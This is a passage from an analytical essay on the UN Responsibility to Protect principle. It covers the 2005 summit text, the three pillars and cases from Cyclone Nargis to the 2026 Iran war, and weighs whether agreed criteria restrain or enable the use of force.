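The 2005 text also creates no new right to use force. Stephen Stedman, an adviser to Annan on UN reform, later claimed that the summit had established a norm "to legalize humanitarian intervention". His claim is hard to reconcile with the wording, in which governments promised to act through the Council and in accordance with the Charter. The Charter already allowed the Council to authorize force.

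After six months of persuasion, the Council reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139 in resolution 1674 of April 2006, on protecting civilians in war. It referred to them again that August in resolution 1706, on Darfur. These resolutions make it harder for Council members to deny that they accepted R2P, but they do not turn "prepared to" into an obligation, because the Council reaffirmed the text with all its qualifications.

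A political commitment can still matter even though no court can enforce it. Luck observes that some governments that endorsed this one had not joined the relevant human rights and humanitarian treaties. Critics can now hold those governments to their promise.

### Three pillars

By 2008 the principle was in difficulty at the UN. Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, chose Edward Luck as his adviser on R2P, at a salary of one dollar a year. According to Bellamy, members of the Assembly's budget committee resisted the appointment and agreed only on condition that Luck's job title omit the phrase "responsibility to protect".

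Ban responded with an interpretation that gave military force a smaller place. In the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009), he divided the 2005 text into three pillars:

- Pillar one is the responsibility of each state to protect its populations from the four crimes and from incitement to them. It covers everyone in the country, whether or not they are nationals.
- Pillar two is the commitment of other states and organizations to help it do so, for example by training its police or supporting bodies that settle disputes.
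- Pillar three is the responsibility of UN members to act together, promptly and firmly, once a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its people. The response can be diplomatic, and it includes force only if the Council authorizes it.

Governments did not use the word "pillar" in 2005, and the text they agreed on does not fit the pillar scheme exactly. Sulyok notes that the promise to help states build their capacity comes at the end of paragraph 139, after the passage on collective action. Still, the scheme is faithful to the substance of the text, and it makes clear that most of what governments accepted does not concern war.

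Ban said the pillars have no set sequence, so other states need not spend years assisting a government that has decided to massacre its citizens before they respond under pillar three. A failure to prevent a crisis therefore does not bar states from reacting to it, a point on which ICISS had contradicted itself. Last resort still applies, because paragraph 139 allows collective action only if peaceful means are inadequate.

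The 2009 report also slightly reopened the question of authority. Ban noted that the General Assembly could play a part under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure, although paragraph 139 mentions only the Council for collective action. Sulyok considers such a role consistent with the Charter but thinks it conflicts with the restrictive wording of 2005. He points out that the Secretary-General avoided naming the procedure in his 2012 report on pillar three.

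### Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in early May 2008 and left well over 100,000 people dead or missing. The military government obstructed foreign relief workers while survivors in the Irrawaddy delta lacked food, clean water and shelter. France invoked R2P and tried to persuade the Security Council to authorize the delivery of aid by force. Bellamy reports that China, Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, all Council members at the time, criticized the attempt.

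Under the 2001 wording, Nargis met the just cause threshold, which covered natural catastrophes that a state would not or could not deal with.

Even if the situation had met the threshold, an intervention would probably have failed the tests of reasonable prospects and last resort. Relief workers need access to villages, safe roads and the cooperation of local officials, and foreign troops fighting Myanmar's army would have had none of these. Aircraft could have dropped supplies, but without people on the ground to distribute them, the weakest survivors might have received none. Diplomacy also had some prospect of success. Later in May, after talks with Ban and neighbouring governments, the generals agreed to admit foreign aid workers, though people may have died during the delay.

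Under the 2005 wording, the argument for intervention fails at an earlier step, because a cyclone is not one of the four crimes. Governments could apply the text to Nargis only by claiming that the generals were committing a crime against humanity by withholding relief. In principle, withholding relief can be such a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, treats deliberately depriving people of food and medicine as a form of extermination if the aim is to destroy part of a population. But the deprivation must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Withholding relief out of suspicion of foreigners or indifference to suffering would not meet that definition, however many people died. Governments would have needed evidence of the generals' aims, and they had little in the first weeks.

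Luck opposed extending R2P to the cyclone on political, legal and practical grounds. Many governments already feared that powerful states would use the principle to interfere in the domestic affairs of weaker ones, and a looser definition would have confirmed their fears. Bellamy likewise saw no case for R2P at first sight in the Carnegie Council interview *Alex Bellamy on the Responsibility to Protect* (2009), and he thought the label would have antagonized the government whose permission the relief agencies needed. Luck reported that by August 2008 Ban was resisting appeals to extend R2P beyond the four crimes. In his 2009 report, Ban wrote that applying R2P to natural disasters would undermine the 2005 consensus, although he left member states free to widen the principle.

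These are good reasons to keep the principle narrow if its value depends on broad agreement. But a narrow principle does not help the people in the delta, who were in the same danger whether a crime or a storm had caused it. A government can let its citizens die on a scale that would count as an atrocity if soldiers had killed them, and still fall outside R2P as governments defined it.

The narrower definition did not reduce the Council's powers. The Council can authorize force over any situation it finds to be a threat to the peace, and Bellamy notes that it had already approved Chapter VII missions in Haiti and Côte d'Ivoire over crises that did not reach the R2P threshold. It could have done the same for Myanmar without mentioning R2P. China, which opposed the French proposal, could have vetoed a resolution under either definition.

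## What happened when atrocities met the test

Later crises can show what became of the 2005 text, but not whether the 2001 tests work as rules, because governments never adopted those tests. The 2001 tests are still useful for judging which of their conditions an intervention would have met.

The 2005 text is hard to violate by declining to use force, because governments promised only to decide case by case. Observers can check whether the Security Council responded to the four crimes in the "timely and decisive manner" that paragraph 139 describes, and whether states that used force had the Council's authorization.

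### Kenya in 2007 and 2008

On 30 December 2007, Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Mwai Kibaki had won re-election. Supporters of his rival, Raila Odinga, believed the government had rigged the count. Over the next two months, riots, police shootings and ethnic attacks killed about 1,100 people, and several hundred thousand fled their homes. In the Rift Valley, armed groups drove out members of Kibaki's ethnic group, the Kikuyu, and Kikuyu gangs took revenge elsewhere.

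The death toll is low for "large scale" loss of life, and it falls short of Pape's standard. The expulsions are better grounds for just cause, as possible ethnic cleansing. But military intervention would have failed the test of last resort, because mediation had barely begun. The African Union asked Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, to lead a panel of mediators, and he reached Nairobi on 22 January 2008. The Security Council's contribution was a statement on 6 February supporting the talks. On 28 February the two rivals agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister, and most of the violence then stopped.

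Annan said he had seen the crisis through the lens of R2P, and supporters of the principle often cite Kenya as its clearest success. There is little evidence that the principle caused the success. African mediators had been settling disputes for decades before 2005, and both Kenyan leaders had their own reasons to accept a deal. Kenya is better evidence for the order of measures in paragraph 139, because peaceful means were adequate and states therefore had no grounds for considering force.

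### Libya and Côte d'Ivoire in 2011

Libyan security forces began killing protesters in mid-February 2011. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Muammar Gaddafi and his family, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's forces then retook several towns from rebels and approached Benghazi. On 17 March, about a month after the first killings, the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Western aircraft began bombing two days later.

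Just cause depended mainly on what would have happened in Benghazi, a city of nearly 700,000 people. Gaddafi had promised "no mercy", and President Barack Obama said one more day's delay could have led to a massacre. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Gaddafi had directed the threat at rebels who kept fighting, and that his troops had not massacred civilians in the towns they retook. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the evidence did not support the prediction of a massacre. ICISS asked for "clear evidence of likely" killing, which is less than proof, but the decision was made so fast that there was little time to verify the danger. It also left African Union mediators little time to try for a ceasefire.

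The operation soon went beyond protecting Benghazi. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, though they accepted that their mandate was not to remove him by force. NATO kept bombing until rebels had captured Tripoli and, in October, killed him. The longer campaign can be defended on the grounds that ICISS allowed states to disable a regime's capacity to kill, and Gaddafi's forces were still shelling Misrata for weeks after Benghazi was safe. That defence became weaker as the rebels advanced on towns that supported Gaddafi. Libya later fell into a second civil war, which suggests that the coalition had planned badly for the aftermath.

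Thirteen days after the Libya vote, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1975 on Côte d'Ivoire. Laurent Gbagbo had lost the November 2010 presidential election to Alassane Ouattara but refused to leave office, and his forces had fired heavy weapons into pro-Ouattara districts of Abidjan. About 3,000 people died in the crisis. UN peacekeepers had been in the country since 2004 with authority to protect civilians. The resolution reaffirmed that they could use "all necessary means", including to stop attacks with heavy weapons. On 4 April UN and French helicopters began destroying Gbagbo's artillery, and a week later Ouattara's troops captured him.

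Côte d'Ivoire met the tests more clearly than Libya did. African governments had spent four months on mediation, and sanctions had failed, so last resort is easy to defend. The peacekeepers were already there, which improved the prospects of success. Right intention is less certain, because the helicopters helped decide a contest for power, and Russia questioned whether the UN was entitled to take sides. Ouattara's forces had also taken part in killing hundreds of people in the western town of Duékoué a few days earlier. The operation is not a clear case of force without the state's consent, because the UN recognized Ouattara as president and he supported it.

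### Syria

Just cause was easier to establish in Syria, and the Council did far less. Security forces began shooting protesters in March 2011. By 4 October, when the Council voted on its first draft resolution, the UN had counted more than 2,600 deaths. The draft condemned the violence and said the Council would consider further measures after 30 days. It contained no sanctions and did not authorize force. Nine members voted for it and four abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia was also Syria's ally and had a naval base there, so it might have vetoed the draft even without the Libyan precedent.

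The UN human rights office later estimated that the Syrian war killed about 307,000 civilians between March 2011 and March 2021. The last-resort criterion was arguably met by August 2012, when Annan, who was mediating again, resigned after his ceasefire collapsed. The main obstacle was still the criterion of reasonable prospects, as Pape had argued. It became harder to meet in September 2015, when Russian aircraft began fighting on the government's side, because a campaign against the Syrian army then risked a war with a permanent member of the Security Council.

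The Council did agree on narrower measures. It required Syria to give up its chemical weapons after an attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and in July 2014 it allowed aid convoys to cross the border without the government's permission. *R2P References in United Nations Security Council Resolutions and Presidential Statements* (2026), a list kept by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy organization in New York, includes seven resolutions on Syria between 2014 and 2018. All seven mention the Syrian authorities' responsibility to protect their population, and none authorizes force against those authorities.

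In August 2013 Britain published three conditions under which, it claimed, a state could lawfully use force without Security Council authorization: convincing evidence of extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale, no practicable alternative, and force that is necessary and proportionate. Few other governments accept this legal claim. The conditions closely resemble just cause, last resort and proportional means, but they omit reasonable prospects, which was the hardest test to meet in Syria. Parliament voted against military action that month, but the government relied on the same conditions when it joined American and French strikes on chemical weapons sites in April 2018.

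### Myanmar, Gaza and Sudan

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacking villages of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, after Rohingya militants raided police posts. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 Rohingya in the first month. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Both of the commission's forms of harm were present, as were the crimes in the 2005 text. But most of the refugees had left within weeks, before any state could have assembled an intervention force. Later military action would have had to reverse the expulsion by confronting a large army in a country bordering China.

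The Security Council responded to the violence in Myanmar with a statement on 6 November 2017 that stressed the government's "primary responsibility" to protect its population. It adopted no resolution on the violence until December 2022, nearly two years after the army seized power in a coup. That resolution demanded an end to the fighting but imposed no sanctions, and China, India and Russia abstained. Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, still represents the government that the army overthrew. In July 2026 he put the deaths since the coup at more than 8,000 and asked for a resolution under Chapter VII, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*.

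Governments disagree about both the facts in Gaza and which rules apply. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By the end of November 2025, Israel's military campaign had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects the finding and says it is defending itself against an enemy that fights from among civilians.

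In Gaza, as in Darfur, the 2001 threshold does not require genocidal intent, but ICISS did not explain how to treat civilians who die in attacks on military targets. The 2005 text is easier to apply because it covers war crimes with no minimum scale. But both texts give the main responsibility to the state whose population is in danger. Hamas ran Gaza's government, Israel controlled most of its borders, and many governments do not recognize Palestine as a state.

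A military intervention to stop Israel would almost certainly have failed the reasonable prospects test, because Israel has strong armed forces, American support and, it is widely believed, nuclear weapons. That does not explain the Council's inaction on milder measures. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States vetoed six drafts that called for a ceasefire or pauses in the fighting, none of which proposed force. After a ceasefire in October 2025, the Council authorized an international stabilization force that would work with Israel and Egypt. Neither that resolution nor any other on Gaza appears in the Global Centre's list.

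Sudan's war began on 15 April 2023, when the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), began fighting each other. The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed militias that had attacked Darfur twenty years earlier. UN experts estimated that the RSF and its allies killed between 10,000 and 15,000 people in the city of El Geneina in 2023, many of them from the Masalit ethnic group. Estimates of the death toll for the whole war are very uncertain, but in 2024 the American envoy, Tom Perriello, said that as many as 150,000 people might have died. In January 2025 the United States declared that the RSF had committed genocide.

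The massacre in El Fasher is especially hard to excuse, because the Council had plenty of warning. In June 2024 it demanded that the RSF lift its siege of the city, with only Russia abstaining. The RSF kept up the siege for another 16 months, captured the city in October 2025 and killed thousands of people. In September 2024, a UN fact-finding mission had recommended an independent force to protect civilians. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council the next month that the conditions for deploying one successfully did not exist, which is a judgement about reasonable prospects. Russia then vetoed a draft resolution on protecting civilians, which authorized no troops and had the support of every other member.

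Guterres may have been right. Two armies were fighting over a large country, foreign governments were supplying them, and no state had offered a force of the necessary size. But the prospects of success depend partly on what governments are willing to contribute, so a government that refuses to send troops can cite the lack of troops as a reason an intervention would fail.

### Russia's claim over Georgia

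Some governments have invoked protection while bypassing the Council. In August 2008 Georgia attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, where Russian peacekeepers were stationed, and Russia sent in its army. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russian law obliged his government to exercise its "responsibility to protect". Russian officials accused Georgia of genocide and said that about 2,000 civilians had died. Russian investigators later reduced the figure to 162, and an inquiry commissioned by the European Union found no basis for the genocide charge.

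Russia's claim that it was protecting people in South Ossetia in 2008 fails most of the 2001 ICISS tests. Many of those people had recently received Russian passports, and ICISS had excluded the rescue of a state's own nationals from just cause. Russian troops moved well beyond South Ossetia into the rest of Georgia, farther than protection required. Two weeks after the ceasefire, Russia recognized South Ossetia as independent, although ICISS had ruled out changing borders as an aim. Russia also did not ask the Security Council for authorization, and in its formal letter to the Council it invoked self-defence.

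Evans and other supporters of R2P rejected the claim within weeks, using the criteria to explain why. The episode shows that criteria can help outsiders judge an invasion while doing little to stop it. Russia continued to use the language of protection, saying in 2014 that it was saving Russian speakers in Crimea and in 2022 that its full invasion of Ukraine was meant to stop a genocide.

### The January killings and the war on Iran

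In January 2026 Iran's government killed thousands of people to suppress protests that had begun in late December. Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday's *The Responsibility to Protect and the War Against Iran* (Project Syndicate, 2026) cites Amnesty International estimates of between 5,000 and 20,000 deaths or more. Reza's *When guns are turned on the people* cites a report by doctors in Iran of at least 16,500 deaths, though an internet blackout made independent checks difficult. President Donald Trump promised that if Iran killed peaceful protesters, the United States would "come to their rescue", in a post quoted in New Savanna's *How humanitarian concern became perverted into a justification for war* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

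The United States claimed that its attack on Iran was self-defence under Article 51. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, found in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter to the Security Council failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. Some commentators still connected the war with R2P. Perry argued in *Is the Iran War Justified?* that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were putting the principle into practice, probably without meaning to.

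In a *New York Times* essay of 7 March, published in Spanish by La Nación as *Cómo las buenas intenciones ayudaron a allanar el camino de Trump*, Amanda Taub argued that the effort to create a humanitarian exception to the rules against force had weakened those rules. She warned that leaders such as Trump and Vladimir Putin could now exploit the weakness, but called the idea that R2P had caused their wars ridiculous. She quoted the human rights scholar Kate Cronin-Furman on "zombie norms", rules that no longer restrain anyone but still have rhetorical uses.

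Taub also interviewed Weiss, the commission's research director, who recalled that the commissioners thought a regional body or a "coalition of the willing" might substitute for the Council if it refused to act. He added that anything can be such a coalition. His account is more permissive than the 2001 report's wording, but it suggests that critics who think the report leaves room to bypass the Council are not simply misreading it.

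Singer and Pawnday replied on 26 March to a *New York Times* essay they did not name, evidently Taub's. They objected that it offered a false choice between leaving the Tutsi to die in 1994 and accepting the war on Iran. The Trump administration, they wrote, had justified the strikes mainly as self-defence, not as protection of Iranians. They also pointed out that the 2005 text requires Council authorization and that Evans had always insisted on further criteria for using force.

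The 2005 text's requirement of Council authorization refutes anyone who cites the text in support of the war. Singer and Pawnday's appeal to the criteria is weaker, because they call the criteria a critical element of the norm even though governments left nearly all of them out in 2005. They also too readily treat the official justification as the whole case for war. In *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, Pattison pointed out that American politicians did use humanitarian rhetoric, though he thought the war had even weaker humanitarian grounds than the invasion of Iraq.

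Taub's causal argument also has a problem. NATO bombed Yugoslavia on humanitarian grounds two years before the ICISS report, so governments did not need R2P to justify force in this way, though it may have made the justification sound more respectable. If R2P had created a useful legal loophole, the American letter could have cited it, but the letter relied on self-defence.

Under the 2001 tests, the killings in January probably met the just cause threshold, since even the lowest estimate is in the thousands. But by 28 February the coalition would have needed evidence that more mass killing was under way or imminent. Roth had raised the same difficulty about Iraq, where the worst killings were 15 years old, but in Iran the gap was only weeks and the same security forces remained in place. Right intention is much harder to defend, because Trump's main complaint was Iran's nuclear programme,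 parts of which the United States had already bombed in 2025. Air strikes are also a poor way to stop police and militias from shooting people in the streets, and an apparent American strike killed dozens of people at a primary school. In an article of 4 March, Evans called the conflict a "war of choice" and concluded that it had not met the conditions for moral legitimacy (Evans 2026).

### One hundred resolutions

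By 29 May 2026, the Global Centre's list contained 100 Council resolutions and 17 presidential statements that refer to R2P. Only four of the resolutions predate the Libyan crisis. The wording has also become easier to negotiate. Governments needed six months for resolution 1674 but only two or three weeks for some resolutions after 2011, according to the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2016).

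The total exaggerates how much the Council has accepted. The list counts any mention of a government's responsibility to protect its people, and only seven of the resolutions cite paragraphs 138 and 139 in the passages it quotes. Most of the others remind a government of its own duty, which is pillar one and commits nobody else to act. The list has also become repetitive, as all 18 resolutions since May 2021 concern South Sudan, the Central African Republic or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UN peacekeepers were already working with the government's consent. The last entry about Sudan's government dates from July 2018, so the list doesn't cover the current war there.

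Several of the 100 resolutions allow troops to use force, but usually with the host government's agreement. In 2012 and 2013, for example, the Council authorized African-led missions in Mali and the Central African Republic that the authorities there had requested or accepted. Resolution 1706 of 2006 authorized peacekeepers in Darfur to use force but invited Sudan's consent. Sudan refused, and the mission never deployed there. Only resolution 1973, on Libya, clearly authorized force against the will of a functioning government. Côte d'Ivoire would be a second case only if one regards Gbagbo as its legitimate leader.

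Aidan Hehir, a political scientist at the University of Westminster, considers this a record of failure. In *Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect* (2019), he argued that governments readily affirm R2P because it requires little of them. They can praise the principle, interpret it to suit themselves and behave as before, so frequent references to it are not evidence that it works. He regards the intervention in Libya as an exception that depended on the permanent members' interests at the time.

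In his 2015 book defending the principle, Bellamy compared the Council's record since its adoption with its record before. In 1994 the Council reduced its peacekeeping force in Rwanda during the genocide. Since then it has regularly told peacekeepers to protect civilians, and it usually discusses how to respond to atrocities more than whether they fall within its remit. Bellamy also argued that a principle can influence governments without determining what they do, so failures such as Syria do not prove that the principle has no effect.

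Bellamy is right that R2P never promised a rescue in every case, but many of the changes he credits to it have other possible causes. The Council, for example, first gave peacekeepers an explicit mandate to protect civilians in Sierra Leone in 1999, two years before the ICISS report. Hehir's argument cannot account for atrocities that governments decided against because they feared the reaction, since nobody can observe them. On the use of force, however, the record favours Hehir. The Council has authorized force against an unwilling government once in over twenty years, and permanent members have vetoed far milder measures on Syria, Gaza and Sudan.

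Iran showed how easily a government can endorse the aim of the Responsibility to Protect. In July 2026, six months after its government killed thousands of protesters, its representative told the General Assembly that Iran "attaches great importance to the noble objective of fighting egregious crimes" (Aref (2026), in *Delegation's Statement at General Assembly*).

### The 2026 report and debate

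*Sustained implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's annual report on the subject, counts more than 120 armed conflicts in 2025 and more than 48,000 deaths from them in the year to November. It acknowledges that other states have "too often" neither prevented atrocities nor protected the people at risk.

Most of its remedies concern prevention. It asks governments to appoint officials who watch for early signs of atrocities, and compares this to how health agencies look for epidemics. A short passage on collective action repeats the 2005 wording and notes that others have asked the permanent members to restrain their use of the veto, and that the General Assembly can turn to "Uniting for Peace" if the Council is unable to act. The passage proposes no tests for the use of force. The emphasis on prevention helps keep the support of governments that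 fear intervention, but it gives the Council no guidance once prevention has failed.

The Assembly debated the report on 6 July 2026. Fifty states and two regional organizations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Most reaffirmed the 2005 commitment. Speakers representing 68 states raised Gaza when they complained of double standards, and most of those who discussed the Security Council criticized its failure to act in time. Rwanda's delegate said the main problem was now a lack of early action rather than a lack of early warning, because political considerations too often shield those responsible.

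Cuba objected to the principle itself. Its delegate complained that there were no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, and that such decisions were subjective and open to abuse. Under the 2005 text, the Security Council decides on collective action, but governments had dropped the criteria that might have guided its decisions, partly because some of them feared the same abuse.

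## Whether agreed criteria restrain force, enable it or do neither

Cuba's complaint rests on the assumption that clear criteria would make R2P harder to abuse. Thakur, who helped draft the 2001 report, thought so too, but some of the governments that kept criteria out of the 2005 text feared that they would make abuse easier. Bellamy identified three purposes that supporters wanted criteria to serve: limiting abuse, creating an expectation that the world will act, and legitimizing force that the Security Council has not authorized. He examined each in 2008 and concluded that the loss of the criteria had been "politically inevitable and practically inconsequential".

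### Making pretexts harder to sustain

The argument that criteria restrain force has four premises:

1. A government that goes to war for strategic reasons often wants others to believe that it is protecting people, because it needs their votes, their bases or their silence.
2. Without agreed criteria, it can choose the standard by which others judge it.
3. With agreed criteria, it has to claim that it meets every test, and a war fought for other reasons will usually fail at least one.
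4. Other governments will notice the failure and withhold their support.

Iraq is good evidence for the third premise. Roth could show test by test where the humanitarian case for the invasion failed, and Tesón could defend the war only by proposing a lower threshold. The fourth premise is weaker. Russia's claim to be protecting South Ossetia failed most of the tests, and only a few states joined Russia in recognizing the region's independence, but Russian troops stayed there.

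Bellamy objected that governments can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether a crisis has crossed it, or about what to do next. NATO and Russia disagreed about whether the situation in Kosovo was grave enough for war. Governments more or less agreed that the situation in Darfur was grave, but not on how to respond or how far Sudan's government was responsible. Even supporters of R2P were divided over armed intervention there. The International Crisis Group, which Evans then led, argued against it in 2006, while the writers Samantha Power and Eric Reeves disagreed.

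Last resort and reasonable prospects depend on forecasts, which is a serious objection to the hope that criteria would reduce disputes to questions of fact. Criteria can still help by narrowing the disagreement. Governments arguing about whether an invasion of Darfur would work have already accepted that the killing there concerns other countries as well as Sudan.

Another objection is that officials who have already decided on war can use the criteria to justify it by writing a paragraph under each heading. But governments can do this without a list. Bellamy points out that the United States defended the bombing of Yugoslavia simply by arguing that a moral duty to protect Kosovo's Albanians overrode the legal ban on force. Criteria are easiest to misuse when a government can choose which tests to include, because having to meet all of them makes a weak case easier to expose.

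Bellamy also thought that the 2005 text had made concern about abuse largely unnecessary. Because only the Council can authorize force under that text, criteria would restrain only the Council, which already needs nine votes and the consent of its permanent members. The closest thing to abuse he could find was Operation Turquoise, the French mission that the Council approved near the end of the Rwandan genocide. Many observers thought France's main aim was something other than protection, but critics' complaint was that its troops had saved too few people.

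The intervention in Libya weakened this argument three years later. A permanent member can veto an operation before it starts, but the veto gives it no control over how other states use a mandate once the Council has approved it.

### Making inaction harder to excuse

Criteria are also supposed to help people whom no government is eager to rescue. If governments have accepted that mass killing can justify force, they can no longer dismiss a massacre as an internal matter. Opponents of intervention then have to say which criterion it fails, and others can check their answer. If the answer is weak, embarrassment may lead them to abstain instead of vetoing, or to contribute troops they would otherwise have withheld.

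The scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Justin Morris applied this reasoning to Darfur. They suggested that Russia and China might have felt compelled to abstain if the Council had voted on an intervention presented as the only way to end the catastrophe. Bellamy doubted this, because China had threatened to veto much milder measures, including no-fly zones and comprehensive targeted sanctions. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the Arab League and the Organization of the Islamic Conference supported China's position, so it was unclear who would have pressured it.

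The language of responsibility can help those who want to do nothing. According to E-IR's *From the ICISS Report to the 2005 World Summit*, Bellamy found that it had enabled opponents of intervention in Darfur "to legitimise arguments against action" by appealing to where the primary responsibility lay. The precautionary tests carry the same risk, because a government can word an excuse for doing nothing exactly as it would word an honest judgement that an intervention would fail. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government is supporting any other measure that might save lives.

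A more basic objection is that states already have enough rules and lack the will to act. In Rwanda, the Council withdrew troops even though the Genocide Convention was in force. Bellamy also notes that the Council agreed on missions in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo without any thresholds. The reply is that political will can change, and that a public commitment can make it harder to refuse. That seems most plausible when a refusal is easy to reverse, as with a vote for sanctions, and least plausible when soldiers would have to die. Yet permanent members vetoed even mild measures on Syria, Gaza and Sudan after accepting in 2005 that the four crimes concern everyone, so a longer list of tests would probably have added little pressure.

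Some governments, including the United States in 2005, worried that advance rules would remove flexibility. A fixed threshold might commit them to an unwise war, or stop them from responding to a disaster that its drafters had not foreseen. The 2001 tests largely avoid committing governments to war because they permit force without requiring it. Broad terms such as "large scale" leave more room to respond to unforeseen disasters, but they restrain governments less than a fixed figure like Pape's would.

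### Judging force the Council has not authorized

Bellamy observes that since scholars first discussed criteria in the 1970s, their most frequently cited purpose has been to legitimize intervention without the Council's authorization. A permanent member will sometimes block a rescue to protect an ally. If a coalition acts anyway, other states have to decide whether to condemn, punish, help or ignore it. The argument is that with shared criteria, those states could base their decision on the operation's merits rather than their alliances, and the coalition could predict their reaction before it acted.

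Bellamy objected that the coalition would say the criteria were met, its critics would say they were not, and every other government would decide for itself. International law on force and on crimes such as genocide already gives them common terms for that argument, and he could not see what criteria would add.

His objection is strongest during a crisis. Afterwards, investigators can establish much that was uncertain at the time, and they can use the agreed tests to decide what to look for. The inquiry into the Georgian war, for example, could conclude that the charge of genocide had no basis. But nobody was obliged to commission that inquiry or act on its findings, and a verdict a year later comes too late to prevent the deaths caused by an unjustified invasion.

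Shared tests for unauthorized force also have a drawback, because governments have less reason to seek the UN Security Council's approval if they expect others to forgive an operation that meets the tests.

E-IR's *The Case for Criteria* argues that R2P already has informal criteria. The four crimes supply just cause, and the 2005 text requires Council authorization and a form of last resort. International humanitarian law binds the intervening forces, proportionality is an established legal principle, and the duty to keep to the Council's mandate serves much the same purpose as right intention. Sceptics such as Bellamy mostly doubt that states will agree on formal criteria, while optimists such as Evans mostly want guidelines for Council decisions, so both could be right.

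The claim is convincing for just cause and authority but less so for right intention. A mandate to use "all necessary measures" is so broad that states can follow its wording while pursuing their own aims, as critics said of NATO in Libya. The article proposes that states openly acknowledge the existing conditions and then agree on how to interpret them. It adds that anyone who believes in a legal *duty* to intervene needs such conditions, because there can hardly be a duty to start a war that would be wrong to fight.

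### Moral hazard

The arguments so far concern how criteria affect outside governments, but criteria could also influence rebels, who can read them too. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean the tendency of people protected against a risk to take more of it, as when an insured driver becomes careless. Alan Kuperman, the political scientist who later questioned the danger to Benghazi, applied the idea to humanitarian intervention.

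On his account, a weak minority would normally avoid rebelling against a government that can crush it. If outside states promise to intervene once a government kills enough civilians, rebellion becomes more attractive. Rebels can attack police and soldiers, expecting the government to take revenge on their community, and use the deaths to get outside help. In most cases the help comes late or never, and civilians suffer reprisals that the promise made more likely.

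Kuperman's main evidence came from the Balkans, where he interviewed leaders who had chosen to fight. He argued that Bosnian Muslim leaders knew the Serbs were much better armed but pressed for independence in 1992 because they expected outside support. In Kosovo, most Albanians had resisted peacefully for years before the Kosovo Liberation Army began its attacks. Hashim Thaçi, one of its leaders, told the BBC in 2000 that the group had known its attacks would bring retaliation against civilians. According to Bellamy, Kuperman also claimed that talk of intervention in 1998 emboldened the group to provoke Serbian reprisals and refuse compromise.

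Kosovo supports the theory best, since its leaders admitted that they foresaw the reprisals. But other causes pushed Albanians towards violence. The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 did nothing for Kosovo, which discredited the leaders who had urged patience. When Albania's government collapsed in 1997, looters emptied its arms depots and weapons became cheap in Kosovo. Rebels who expect repression whatever they do may also fight simply because submission looks no safer.

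The general pattern is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the number of armed conflicts fell between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, as the idea of intervention spread. If the prospect of rescue caused many rebellions, the number should have risen. The end of the Cold War may have contributed to the decline, so moral hazard could still have operated in particular cases, but its effect seems too small to dominate the overall trend.

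Kuperman proposed four remedies, which Bellamy considered sensible:

- Do not intervene unless the government's response is "grossly disproportionate".
- Spend substantial resources on persuading governments to address the grievances of non-violent movements.
- Do not use coercion to change a regime or make it surrender sovereignty without first deploying enough troops to protect civilians from a backlash.
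- Deliver relief in ways that give rebels as little benefit as possible.

Bellamy added that governments should promise only what they are prepared to deliver. He argued that R2P, properly understood, discourages rebellion because it leaves governments considerable room to fight rebels before the four crimes are at issue.

A high threshold removes the incentive to provoke a massacre only for rebels whose government would respond with restraint. Rebels facing a brutal government may conclude that they need to provoke a larger one. The 2005 text also gives governments less room than Bellamy suggests, because it sets no minimum scale for war crimes.

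The 2001 version of last resort may worsen the moral hazard problem. It counts negotiations as failed when *either* side refuses concessions, so rebels can help to satisfy the test by rejecting a reasonable offer. A stricter version would count them as failed only if the government would have rejected a compromise. But even that rule would punish civilians for the conduct of fighters they may not support, which makes it hard to include moral hazard in the criteria as a reason to refuse rescue. Kuperman's proposal to help non-violent movements avoids this difficulty because it rewards restraint before any massacre occurs.

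### Restatements after Libya

In 2005 Russia and China resisted criteria because coalitions might use them to bypass the Council. The war in Libya raised a different problem for states wary of intervention, because the Council had approved the operation. Some of these states then asked for criteria themselves.

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, introduced the phrase "responsibility while protecting" at the General Assembly in September 2011, according to the Brazilian government. She said that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect but little about responsibility while protecting, according to *Brazil's Responsibility while Protecting*, and her ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, set out the details in a concept note that November. Ruan Zongze, vice-president of a research institute attached to China's foreign ministry, then proposed that China adopt "responsible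 protection" as its position in China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012).

The table compares their conditions with the test that Britain published in August 2013 for use in Syria.

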